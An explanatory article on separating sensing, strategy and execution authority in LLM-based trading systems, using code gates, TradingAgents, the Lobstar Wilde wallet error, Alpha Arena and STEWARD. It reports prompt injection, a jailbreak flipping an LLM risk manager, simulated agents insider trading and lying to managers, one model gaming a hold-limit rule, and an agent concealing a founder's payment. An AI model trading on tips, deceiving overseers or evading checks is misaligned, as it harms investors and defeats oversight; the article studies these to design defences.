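# Separating sensing, strategy and execution authority in trading systems built on language models

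## What counts as sensing, strategy and execution

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text that can summarise a news story, answer a question or write code. It cannot buy a share on its own. Developers turn it into an *LLM agent* by connecting it to tools, such as a news search, a price lookup or a broker's order function, which the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a paper on one such trading system, defines LLM agents similarly, as language models that reason over observations and act through tools. Investors already let these agents trade for them. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic accounts by September 2026.

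An agent that reads the news, picks the trade and sends the order can turn one misreading, or one planted sentence, into a purchase before anyone checks it. Some designers therefore divide the work so that no single AI component can trade alone. Whether the division works depends mostly on which piece of software has the key to the brokerage account. Most of the evidence dates from 2026. It comes from simulations, reviews of published designs and *paper accounts*, which are brokerage accounts that simulate trades at live prices with no real money.

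### One purchase, from headline to fill

Suppose at 10:02 a news service publishes a headline about a chipmaker winning a large contract, and a few minutes later an LLM-based system owns fifty of the company's shares.

The *sensing component* gathers the headline, the share price, perhaps a recent filing, and the account's cash and holdings, then summarizes them. It needs keys to a news feed and a price feed, and a login that can read the brokerage account. All of these credentials can be read-only, so a thief who stole them would learn a good deal about the account but could not move any of its money.

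The *strategy component* takes the summary and returns a recommended trade. Its only credential is a key to the language model. A careful designer requires the recommendation to be a *typed proposal*, with fixed fields (asset, side, size, reason) that ordinary code can check. "Increase exposure to semiconductors" is too vague because it doesn't specify an asset or a size. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluations which stop at such an intention, without modelling timing, fills and costs, understate the gap between deciding and trading. A system that stops at the recommendation and has no technical means of placing an order is *advisory-only*.

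The *execution component* turns an accepted recommendation into an order and sends it. Xia and colleagues write this step as a function, $f(D_t) \rightarrow (A_{order}, A_{algo})$, which maps a decision $D_t$ to one or more orders and a method for executing them, such as submitting at once or spreading the purchase over five minutes. Each order has a side (buy or sell), a size, a limit price and a rule for how long it stays open. The component sends orders through the broker's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the broker's computers accept from outside software, and includes a trading key with each request. The broker may reject the order, fill only part of it or respond too late. Otherwise, a seller matches the order and the broker reports the purchase, such as fifty shares at $100.98. After that, the purchase can be reversed only by selling the shares at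 whatever price the market offers.

*Execution authority* is the technical ability to cause a real order, through credentials, keys or an order tool. *Write scope* is the kinds of order that access permits, from none to orders that open positions with unlimited potential losses. Both are properties of the software and don't depend on the prompt. If a broker issues a single key that both reads balances and places orders, a component holding that key has execution authority even if its designer meant it only for sensing.

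Many newer connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, including brokers' systems. With MCP, the order function can appear in the same list of tools as the news search. MCP fixes the format of the connection, but the designer still has to choose which component gets which tool. *QFinZero*, a simulated environment for trading agents, provides market data and news retrieval tools for sensing, and a mock brokerage that tracks each order throughout its lifecycle for execution. The agent handles strategy itself, without a separate set of tools.

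The split also predates LLMs. *Orchestration Framework for Financial Agents* (Li, Grover and colleagues, 2025) assigns each stage of a conventional algorithmic trading system to a pool of agents: data, trading signals, risk, portfolio and execution. Data is sensing, signals and portfolio are strategy, and risk is a check on the others. In the paper's Bitcoin example, which uses historical data alone, the execution agents submit an order only when the checks from all the earlier stages have passed.

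The LLM version is harder because the sensing component reads pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them to change what the agent does (*prompt injection*). Wang and Saxena point out that in trading the attacker may not need an instruction, because a plausible fake news story can have the same effect, and filters that look for instructions miss it. Designers therefore put a *gate* after the strategy component. A gate is deterministic code outside the model that accepts or rejects a proposal or an order, for example by checking its size against a limit before it reaches the market.

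### Separation of duties, and how Barings lost it

Trading firms dealt with a version of this problem long before language models existed. They use separation of duties, which means that the person who can start a transaction must not be the person who confirms and records it. The front office makes trades, and a back office checks each trade against the other side's records, pays for it and books it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea from accounting and financial workflow to control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

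Barings, a London merchant bank, is the standard example of a firm without this separation. Nick Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore and controlled both dealing and settlement. He put losing trades in an error account numbered 88888 and had his back office keep it out of the reports sent to London. Internal auditors pointed out his double role in 1994 and recommended ending it, but Leeson kept both jobs. By the time the bank failed in February 1995, the losses had passed £800 million, more than its entire capital, and ING bought it for one pound.

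Barings had separate settlement clerks and traders in Singapore, but both answered to Leeson. Separating roles without separating authority is also the most common fault in AI systems that copy the layout of a trading firm.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had described the technical counterparts two decades earlier in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists design principles that engineers still use. One is *least privilege*, which says that a program should run with only the permissions its job requires. For the purchase above, the sensing component would have read-only keys and the strategy component would have no brokerage key at all. Another is *separation of privilege*, which says that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because when different parties hold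 the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force describes the *reference monitor*, a check that stands between every program and everything the program might access. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the check, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to test and analyse completely.

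A sentence in a prompt, such as "never hold more than 100 shares", meets none of these conditions. Injected text can override it, nothing forces an order to pass through it, and nobody can exhaustively test a large language model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of studies on LLM trading agents, also concludes from experiments that prompts are no substitute for checks at execution. Fifty lines of ordinary code can meet the conditions if only that code has access to the trading key. If the strategy component can read a file containing a second copy of the key, it can bypass the check.

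*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the idea to LLM agents in general. Agents make proposals, a deterministic policy engine decides on them using signed rules, and the agents cannot write to where the rules are stored. The weak spot, according to the paper, is that an agent can falsify the information it passes to the engine, which then deterministically reaches a wrong verdict. In a trading system, for example, suppose a gate caps a holding at 100 shares but takes the current holding from the proposal itself. It will approve any purchase of up to 100 shares that claims a current holding of zero, however many times the agent submits it.

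### Dividing roles without dividing authority

Suppose a developer replaces one trading agent with six: three analysts, a trader, a risk officer and a manager. Has anything become safer? Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, offer a way of answering that ignores job titles. Pick an outcome $x$, here "a real order reaches the exchange". Then list every group of participants that can bring $x$ about and from which no member can drop out. Call that list $\mathcal{H}(x)$. The number that matters is the size of the smallest group on it:

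$$m(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{H}(x)} |S|$$

They give the example of a bank, where a case handler with no access to payments cannot compensate a client. If the handler has direct access, $m = 1$. If the handler can only request payments and a separate reviewer can only approve them, $m = 2$.

If all six trading agents can call the order tool, $\mathcal{H}(x)$ contains six groups of one, and $m$ is still 1. The attacker just has more agents to choose from. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*. A diagram with six boxes would look the same under *authority separation*, where the added agent has to take part before anything happens.

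Chen and colleagues measured this on coding assistants, so their numbers are not results about trading, but the pattern carries over. They checked who could bring about 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, in 13 configurations of three products. OpenCode's "Plan" mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the planning agent kept its command line, so the mode could reach the same 537 outcomes as the unrestricted "Build" mode, each through a single participant. In OpenAI's Codex, with user approval switched on, the assistant could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only together with the user. The child agents it spawned had the same authority as their parent.

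The count covers only people and models, so it does not include a gate made of ordinary code. A gate works by removing outcomes. With one in place, for example, there may be no group of agents that can place an order for 5,000 shares. The count also does not measure whether the second participant is at all independent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an analyst's complaint that people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can, "by routing through each other". Two agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned article give $m = 2$, but they may well make the same mistake. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, has some built-in splits that agents cannot renegotiate. For instance, an agent that prepares an outgoing letter cannot also deliver it.

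### Which part of TradingAgents could stop an order?

The best-known system in this style is *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which is openly modelled on a trading firm. Four analyst agents study company accounts, social media, news and price patterns. A "bullish" and a "bearish" researcher debate the findings, and a trader then decides on a plan. Three risk debaters (risk-seeking, neutral and conservative) argue over the plan for a set number of rounds, and a fund manager then "approves and executes the trade". Each decision takes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls.

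The trader's duties include placing orders in the market, the risk team's include setting stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once a price falls far enough), and the fund manager gives final approval. The design describes plenty of supervision, but every supervisor is a language model writing text for another language model. The risk team produces a discussion, and the fund manager's approval is also generated text.

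The setup instructions on Tauric Research's *TradingAgents* project page list two keys, one for OpenAI's models and one for a market data supplier. The user enters a ticker and a date, and the software returns a decision, which the example code prints on the screen. A Tauric Research README describes approved orders going to a simulated exchange. Wang and Saxena audited the code of seven academic trading systems, including TradingAgents, and found that none had an order-execution path, or a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

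So no part of TradingAgents could stop an order in code, and the system is advisory-only by omission, since the released version places no orders. Tauric Research's *Changelog* (2026) shows it moving some way towards typed proposals. Since version 0.2.4, in April 2026, the trader and the manager return structured objects, and ordinary code reads the final rating without another model call but does not compare it with a limit. A month earlier, the developers had renamed the component `risk_manager` to `portfolio_manager` to match the description on the screen.

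The risk arises when a user who wants real trades writes the missing twenty lines. Those lines hold all of the execution authority, and whoever writes them decides whether they contain a gate. Where the broker's trading key is stored also matters. The project page suggests keeping keys together in one file in the project folder, and in the design that Xiao and colleagues describe, the technical analyst can execute code. If the trading key is in that file, code from the analyst could in principle read it and place an order while the trader, the risk team and the fund manager are still talking. This is plausible, since two of the seven releases that Wang and Saxena audited ran model-written code directly on the host computer with no sandbox.

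A language model acting as risk manager may be better than no risk manager on ordinary days, but it is weak against an attacker. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports a test in which jailbreaking the risk manager (feeding it text that defeats its instructions) flipped its decision on 95.5 to 98.9 per cent of the days when an attack was possible.

The published results also don't show how much the risk team contributes when nobody is attacking. Xiao and colleagues replayed historical prices from January to March 2024 (a backtest) and compared the whole system with buy-and-hold and four rule-based strategies. They credit the risk debates with keeping the largest fall in value small, but on each of the three stocks they report, at least one rule-based strategy had a smaller fall. Measuring the risk team's contribution would require running the backtest again without it.

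### How rarely designers specify or test the safety parts

This gap is common across the field. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), an earlier survey, advised that trading agents keep research separate from order routing, and found the field uneven on governance requirements of this kind. Xia and colleagues, whose search ran to the end of September 2026, say more bluntly that deployable agents need safety layers outside the model's reasoning: exposure checks before a trade, hard position limits, triggers that respond to losses, and a kill switch. Studies often mention such mechanisms but rarely in enough detail to reproduce them. Even when an architecture includes a risk mechanism, researchers rarely isolate its effect in testing.

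"Rarely" is the surveyors' judgement. They give no count for it, but they cite two recent exceptions, one that makes stop-loss rules an explicit, adjustable layer and one that treats risk bounds as a primary input. They do count how many studies report how a decision becomes an executed trade. Of the 80 studies in their core group, which covers systems that produce trades and are tested in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live, 47 report this. For the other 33, a reader cannot locate the point where a gate would go. The exact figure is uncertain because the surveyors coded 61 of the 80 studies in a single pass.

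Wang and Saxena studied a much smaller sample of 15 academic designs, but they read the code as well as the papers. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a model to respond, and TradingAgents takes over 240 seconds per decision. Four of the seven code releases lack a component that their own paper or documentation describes, such as QuantAgent's risk agent.

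## What happens when one model reads, decides and trades

The main argument for dividing a trading system is that undivided ones have failed. An agent with full control can make a mistake, as happened with a crypto wallet; trade badly, as in a public contest with real money; or do something its owner would forbid, as in simulations of insider trading. A simple limit on transaction size would have prevented the mistake and reduced the trading losses, but it would not have stopped the insider trades.

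### An honest error: the Lobstar Wilde wallet

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced that he had given an LLM agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL). Its job was to turn this into a million dollars and "make no mistakes". Two days later it tried to tip a stranger about $300 and sent him 52 million tokens instead. Pash published a technical retrospective, which SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports most fully.

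The same agent could search the web, read and answer posts on X, use trading protocols and send money from the wallet. Pash had written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations rather than tell it what not to do. Soon after the launch, strangers created a token, $LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who asked for help.

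Then the agent's session crashed because a tool's name was longer than a validation rule allowed. The crash also prevented the conversation from being saved to memory. When Pash restarted the agent, it still had its identity files and long-term notes and resumed tipping, but it had no record that it already owned 52 million tokens. A user calling himself treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent bought a small amount of $LOBSTAR for him, checked the wallet, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

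The agent's error was to use its token balance after the purchase, $b_1$, as the amount purchased. The correct amount is $q = b_1 - b_0$, where $b_0$ is the balance before the purchase. The two amounts are equal only when the wallet starts empty.

SolanaFloor values the tokens at about $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives about $250,000, which was the bot's own figure. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers, so the size of the loss depends on whether it is measured by the quoted price or by what buyers would have paid.

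In Pash's version, the agent interpreted the request correctly but was wrong about its own wallet. If that is right, no filter on incoming messages would have helped. Several other accounts get the cause wrong. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misread request, and Finder describes it similarly. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, adds that the post-mortem ruled out a deliberate prompt injection. Some users suspected a publicity stunt, though HODL FM, a crypto news site, found no public confirmation.

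The system lacked a cap on the value of a single transfer, enforced in code outside the model. A $500 limit would have stopped this transfer, since even the lower valuation is 500 times that. The code would have to calculate the value from the number of tokens and a price feed. If it relied on the agent's description, it would have treated the transfer as a $300 tip and allowed it.

Splitting the agent into three would have helped only by creating a place for the cap. Without the cap, a strategy component with the same gap in its memory would have requested a transfer of 52 million tokens, and an execution component that carried out every request would have sent them. A narrower write scope would also have worked. The private key of an ordinary crypto wallet can sign any transaction, so an agent that can trade with it can also give away everything in the wallet. A credential that allowed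 trades but not withdrawals would have prevented the gift, but it would also have prevented the tipping that had made the bot popular.

The transfer was irreversible. A customer whose agent makes a comparable mistake in a brokerage account may not get the money back either. Finder read the terms of five US platforms that offer AI trading and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

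### Poor judgement: Alpha Arena

Lobstar Wilde's error was easy to recognize afterwards. Bad judgement is harder to spot, because a trade's profit or loss is not a reliable sign of whether the trade was sensible. The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI company Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Four American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two Chinese models (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1) each received $10,000 of real money. They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These are contracts for betting on a rise or fall in price, usually with leverage, meaning that the bet is larger than the money behind it.

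Every two or three minutes, the software sent each model recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model returned a coin, a direction, a quantity, the leverage, a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and an exit plan. Other code passed this on to the exchange, so the models were partly separate from execution. But each model chose the size of its own trades, and Nof1 mentions no rule in that code for rejecting trades that were too large.

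One of Nof1's examples shows how much freedom this left the model. On 19 October Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an account worth $10,259, bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. The exchange would have forcibly closed the position if the price had fallen to $103,972, less than 4 per cent below the purchase price. Instead, the price rose to the model's target of $111,000 about sixteen hours and 443 evaluations later, and an automatic exit took a profit of about $1,800 before fees.

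The crypto news site ForkLog reported in November 2025 that more than half of the models finished with a loss. Grok 4 came fifth with $4,208 and GPT-5 last with $4,126. DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 in profit, before a market downturn shrank its account. Nof1's founder said the company made the test hard on purpose, since language models handle series of numbers badly and had no other information. Nof1 also warns that one short season with one prompt is not enough to rank the models.

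The behaviour Nof1 recorded is more informative than the ranking. Given identical prompts, Qwen 3 often placed bets several times the size of GPT-5's. Qwen 3 also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, although confidence appeared unrelated to results. Confidence still helped determine how much the models bet, because Nof1 had tied position size to it in an attempt to stop them from losing money on fees through constant small trades.

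Small changes in wording also mattered. When an early prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them as oldest to newest, despite explicit notes. When Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, the models behaved inconsistently. In another trial, the rules allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. It issued a new trading plan that changed nothing of substance, then went back to holding. A gate enforcing such a rule in code would have the same problem, because it could check only what the rule counts, in this case consecutive holds.

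Nof1 moved the next round, Season 1.5, to US stocks and ran each model in several configurations. The available reports are thin. According to Aigazine, a news site that draws partly on posts on X, xAI's Grok 4.20 won with a return of 12.11 per cent over two weeks and was the only model to make money. Shortly after the season closed on 3 December 2025, GPT-5.1's account stood at $8,912, Kimi K2 Thinking's at $6,382, Qwen3-Max's at $5,953 and DeepSeek's at $5,940. Aigazine reported that by January 2026 the top account, again Grok 4.20's, had reached $16,968, and a DeepSeek account was second with $12,759. These January figures are for single configurations, not model averages. GPT-5.1's accounts alone ranged from $8,774 to $12,201. Labs have since replaced most of these models.

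A two-week contest like this can't separate skill from luck. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) comes closer by comparing each trade with random choices. (Beta is the return from moving with the market, and alpha is the return a trader adds beyond that.) The six general-purpose agents in the study read public prices and published headlines. Some of them beat SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market, but their trades did no better than random stocks from the same sector, and they sold too early. They bought the stocks with the best news, but the news score didn't predict returns, and they earned as much when the researchers removed the headlines. The minute-by-minute part of the study is small, with ten stocks in its main analysis and a single earnings season.

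Separation would not have turned any of these into good trades, because a gate can limit the size of an order but can't detect that the idea behind it is worthless. If a rule had limited Claude's bitcoin position to the value of its account, the model could have bought about 0.095 bitcoin. The loss at its planned stop would have fallen from roughly $1,030 to $160, and the profit it made from about $1,800 to $280. Giving up some potential profit to reduce the possible loss is worthwhile for an owner with no evidence that the model has skill.

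*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* concludes instead from the same weakness that such an agent is useful for carrying out a plan its owner already trusts. This in effect takes strategy away from the model and leaves it with sensing and execution, nearly the reverse of an advisory-only design.

### Misconduct: the insider-trading experiments

In November 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a simulated test in which GPT-4 acted as the trader at a fictional investment firm. GPT-4 could look up market data, trade shares and write to colleagues. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* describes three sources of pressure: a manager's email saying that the company was doing badly, a run of failed searches for promising trades, and a colleague's forecast of a downturn.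 GPT-4, which had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, then received a tip about an unannounced merger.

GPT-4 bought the tipped stock in about 75 per cent of runs. In about 78 per cent of those trades, it left the tip out of its explanation to its manager, according to a summary of the experiment, *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*. When the researchers followed up on the deceptive reports by asking whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three rates shows that it did all three in roughly half of all runs.

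When the prompt discouraged illegal trades, the rate fell to about 8 per cent. GPT-4 hid the tip in about 95 per cent of the trades that remained, but hidden insider trades still fell from 59 to 8 per cent of all runs. Removing the email about poor results had a similar effect. According to the summary, the model made no illegal trades once all the pressure was removed, but Live Science reports that no scenario brought the rate to zero.

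This is an old result about an old model. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, which are newer than GPT-4 but much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The study varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless, used five kinds of pressure, and ran every combination 100 times. It also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena makes the trade and reports on it. The team's roles closely match the split between sensing, strategy and execution, and the team behaved worse than the single agent.

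| Setting | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, among those trades | Hidden insider trades, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full pressure (2023) | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| GPT-4, discouraged from illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| GPT-4, no email about poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| Seven open-weight models, one agent (2026) | 35.4% | 90.8% | 32% |
| Seven open-weight models, team of agents (2026) | 68.2% | 91.4% | 62% |

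Teams traded on the tip nearly twice as often as single agents, but once they had traded on it, they hid it about as often. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, the rate of insider trades was 41.5 per cent for single agents and 95.6 per cent for teams. Ethical instructions did not close the gap. When agents had these instructions and faced the same pressure, the rate of keeping up a deception through follow-up questions was 71 percentage points higher for teams than for single agents. With ruthless instructions the difference was 19 points, because the single agents were already behaving badly.

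This counts only against the kind of separation that divides roles and nothing else. Maya's role included passing on private market signals as well as public ones. In the sequential version, each agent also received everything the earlier ones had written, so Elena saw the tip along with the others' reasons for acting on it. She could then trade without anyone's consent. Onyame and colleagues did not test a version in which the first agent withholds the tip, or one in which code can refuse the order.

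A size limit would have done little to stop the trade, because insider trades can be ordinary in size. Banks use restricted lists, which name companies whose shares the firm may not trade because someone at the firm has inside information. A gate could enforce such a list, but it would have blocked this trade only if the company was already on it. Here the tip arrived in a message to the agent, so whichever component reads messages first would have to catch it. Separation would help more against the cover-up. If the manager's report comes from a log of the agent's inputs, the manager can see the tip regardless of what the agent writes. The log still wouldn't prove that the tip caused the trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks an agent's own reasoning last as evidence for much the same reason, since stated reasons can differ from whatever produced the trade.

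Training the models worked better than instructing them to behave well. Onyame and colleagues trained them on examples of honest answers unrelated to insider trading, then trained each one further to match the word probabilities of a small, honesty-trained model. The share of runs in which teams hid an insider trade and kept denying it fell from 62 to 15 per cent. That is a big improvement, but an owner would probably not want to rely on this training alone.

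Hogg (2023), in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, wrote that the bot decided to break the law because it thought the risk was worth it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a good objection, arguing that the GPT-4 experiment cannot support such claims about motives. He imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A study that looked only at outcomes would call the machine deceitful a quarter of the time. In the GPT-4 test, the prompt supplied the role, the objective and ready-made reasoning for earlier actions, such as a remark that the risk was acceptable and the potential profit substantial. The researchers also sampled the model's words with a good deal of randomness.

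Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm whatever its cause, and in his own tests on two open-weight model families, what the other party knew did sometimes affect the model's preference for a false answer. His argument matters to someone deciding who gets the trading key mainly because it affects how often they should expect trouble. The 75 per cent figure comes from one prompt that researchers built to apply pressure, so it isn't an estimate of how often a deployed trading agent would break the law.

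The nearest evidence on stronger models comes from outside trading. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a founder who was closing his company. At his request, it sent 11 investors notices with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It left a $35,000 payment to the founder out of a reply to an investor, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked for altered board minutes. In a similar run, it recognized the problem and declined to send the notices. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so the case shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often. The instruction also came from the user, and separating the AI components would not stop an owner who wants the fraud. A mail system that required the lawyer's sign-off would have stopped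 the notices.

### The case for leaving one model in charge

None of this makes a team of models better than one, and there are decent reasons to prefer a single model. Onyame and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela in which single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same thinking budget. The study did not test trading, but it undercuts the assumption that more agents make better decisions.

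Speed is the more obvious advantage. TradingAgents takes over four minutes per decision, while a model in Alpha Arena reviewed its whole account every two or three minutes. The difference matters when exiting a position. If the exchange will close a position after a 4 per cent fall, there may not always be time for several models to confer. The extra speed doesn't help in racing other traders to the news, since the fastest of them act within milliseconds. The agents in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* picked the right kind of news but were too late to profit from it.

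Every connection between components can also fail. The Lobstar Wilde affair began with such a failure, when a tool name did not pass a length check. Alpha Arena's models were confused by two names for the same cash balance, and sometimes misread exit plans they had written themselves. Nof1 expects such confusion to get worse with several agents. It is also difficult to find out why a team of agents failed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

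An owner could also leave the roles combined and give the agent only as much money as they can afford to lose. This is easy to do, and it works as long as someone keeps the account small. GPT-5 could not lose more than its $10,000 in Alpha Arena, however badly it traded. Pash put in $50,000, but within two days strangers had added tokens with a quoted value several times that.

Most of these arguments are against extra models and apply much less to a gate. A few lines of code that compare an order with a limit add almost no delay, and one model can still do all the reading and deciding before the code checks its order. But a gate that caps every order at $10,000 will block the sale of a $67,000 position that is falling in value as well as a reckless purchase. The rules therefore have to treat orders that reduce a position differently from orders that add to it.

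## One system followed from news feed to order

STEWARD is one of the few published designs that describe the gate between the models and the broker in enough detail to follow an order through it. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe how STEWARD's nine LLM agents traded US shares in a paper-trading account for five months with no human approving the trades. The researchers also published the code and prompts. The gate is ordinary code, and it applies far stricter rules to purchases than to sales.

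### What each part can see and do

STEWARD runs six sessions each trading day, and only the morning session can open a position. Four analyst agents do the sensing, a Portfolio Manager sets the strategy, and later components turn its targets into orders or stop them. Two other agents grade past trades and suggest changes to the prompts, but take no part in the day's trading.

| Part | What it sees | What it can do |
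|---|---|---|
| News Intelligence (model) | Up to 50 items from nine news feeds | Report events and the shares they affect |
| Earnings Analyst (model) | Companies' quarterly and annual filings | Report margins, guidance and risks |
| Macro Analyst (model) | Nine economic series, such as bond yields | Suggest how much of the account to invest |
| Technical Analyst (model) | Prices of about 100 shares and funds | Rate each one, with an entry price, a target and a stop |
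| Portfolio Manager (model) | The four reports and the account's record | Set target positions |
| Order constructor (code) | Target positions and live prices | Work out orders |
| Rule engine (code) | Proposed purchases and current holdings | Block a purchase |
| Risk Manager (model) | Plans that passed the rule engine | Reject, edit or shrink a plan |
| Executor (code) | The accepted plan | Send and cancel orders at the broker |
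| Position Reviewer (model) | Current holdings | Sell a holding, reduce it or move its stop |
| Circuit breaker (code) | The day's profit or loss | Cancel purchases and sell everything |

In the chipmaker example, the News Intelligence agent reads the headline about the contract and fills in a form with a sentiment, a level of conviction and a short summary of the likely impact. The Portfolio Manager gets the form and a briefing but never sees the headline, which is a common defence against planted instructions. Code also discards any reported event whose keywords and share symbols appear in neither the day's feeds nor the earlier record. This check catches events the model made up, but it would miss a fake story in the feeds.

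The Portfolio Manager also reads a memory that code compiles from the account's records. It includes the date of each purchase and the reason for it, recent win rates for small and large positions, the Risk Manager's last five verdicts, and the Portfolio Manager's last three decisions. Code looks up the holdings again every morning, which guards against the kind of mistake Lobstar Wilde made.

The output is a typed proposal with a stock symbol, a target weight of at most 20 per cent of the account, a thesis, a level of conviction, and a condition that would prove the thesis wrong. It doesn't specify how many shares to trade and isn't yet an order.

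None of the models has an order tool, but users following the project's README (*quant-agent*, by yebof, Yebo Feng's name on GitHub) put the broker's keys and the model providers' keys in one settings file. This is less risky than in TradingAgents because STEWARD's agents only fill in forms and cannot open the file. If a developer later gave one of them a tool for running code, much of the separation between the models and order execution would be lost, even if the rules stayed the same.

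### From a 12 per cent target to 83 shares

Suppose the account is worth $100,000 and the Portfolio Manager sets a target of 12 per cent for a share trading at $100. That target equals 120 shares, or $12,000. The code also limits the loss on a new position to 0.5 per cent of the account, or $500, if the price falls to its stop. The Technical Analyst has proposed a stop at $94, so each share would lose $6, and the code reduces the order to 83 shares, or $8,300.

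In symbols, with account value $E$, target weight $w$, entry price $p$ and stop price $s$, the number of shares is

$$n = \left\lfloor \min\left(\frac{wE}{p},\ \frac{0.005\,E}{p-s}\right) \right\rfloor = \lfloor \min(120,\ 83.3) \rfloor = 83$$

The risk budget sets the size whenever the stop is further below the entry price, in percentage terms, than $0.5\%/w$. That threshold is about 4.2 per cent for a 12 per cent target and 2.5 per cent for the maximum target of 20 per cent. Plenty of shares move 2.5 per cent in a day, so the distance to the stop probably determines the size of many orders more than the Portfolio Manager's target does.

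Whichever model picks the stop therefore has some influence over the order's size. With a stop at $98, the risk budget would allow 250 shares, so the full 120 would go through. To limit this influence, the code widens any stop that is closer than one average true range, a measure of how far the share usually moves in a day. If that range is $5, the stop moves to $95 and the order falls to 100 shares. If no model supplies a stop, the code sets one two average true ranges below the entry price.

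The code also compares the possible gain with the planned loss. A price target of $109 gives a ratio of 9 to 6, or 1.5, the lowest the Risk Manager should normally accept. If the share rises to $101 before the order goes out, the ratio drops to 8 to 7, or about 1.14, and the executor skips the trade because the ratio is below 1.2. It also skips a purchase if the market price is more than 5 per cent away from the planned entry. However, the ratio depends on the $109 target, which a model chose, and an overoptimistic target lets a poor trade pass. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* identified this weakness in deterministic checks generally.

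The loss can also exceed $500. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explains in its *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders that once a share reaches the stop price, the broker sells at whatever price the market offers. If bad news overnight makes the share open at $85, the 83 shares lose $1,245.

### Rules that the models cannot overrule

Next, the rule engine checks each purchase. It blocks one that would

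- push the account's cash below zero;
- take a single position above 20 per cent of the account;
- take one sector above 40 per cent;
- take net exposure above 90 per cent (bets on a fall offset bets on a rise);
- enter a position without a stop;
- come after a loss of 3 per cent or more that day.

If the portfolio already held $35,000 in technology shares, for example, the $8,300 order for the chipmaker would raise the sector's share to 43.3 per cent, and the engine would block it.

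yebof's README, which in early June 2026 described a slightly earlier version of the code, adds two checks that only produce warnings. One applies when a new purchase and the holdings that move closely with it exceed half the account. The other applies when total exposure strays more than 15 percentage points from the Macro Analyst's suggestion. A large bet on similar companies in different sectors can therefore pass the blocking rules, and it is up to the Risk Manager to object.

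The Risk Manager sees a plan only after the rule engine has passed it, so it cannot approve anything the engine blocked. It can reject the plan, edit individual fields, or multiply all the purchases by a factor between 0 and 1. This gives it slightly more power than a component that can only veto, but its edits go back through the engine and are subject to the same limits. Its independence from the other agents is also limited, because the README gives Claude Opus 4.7 as the default model for all nine agents from 11 May.

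The executor sends sales first and waits for them to fill. Before buying, it checks the day's loss again. It records each order before sending it, so a crash can't leave a purchase unrecorded. As soon as a purchase fills, the executor places a stop order with the broker, where the order stays active even if STEWARD's computer goes down.

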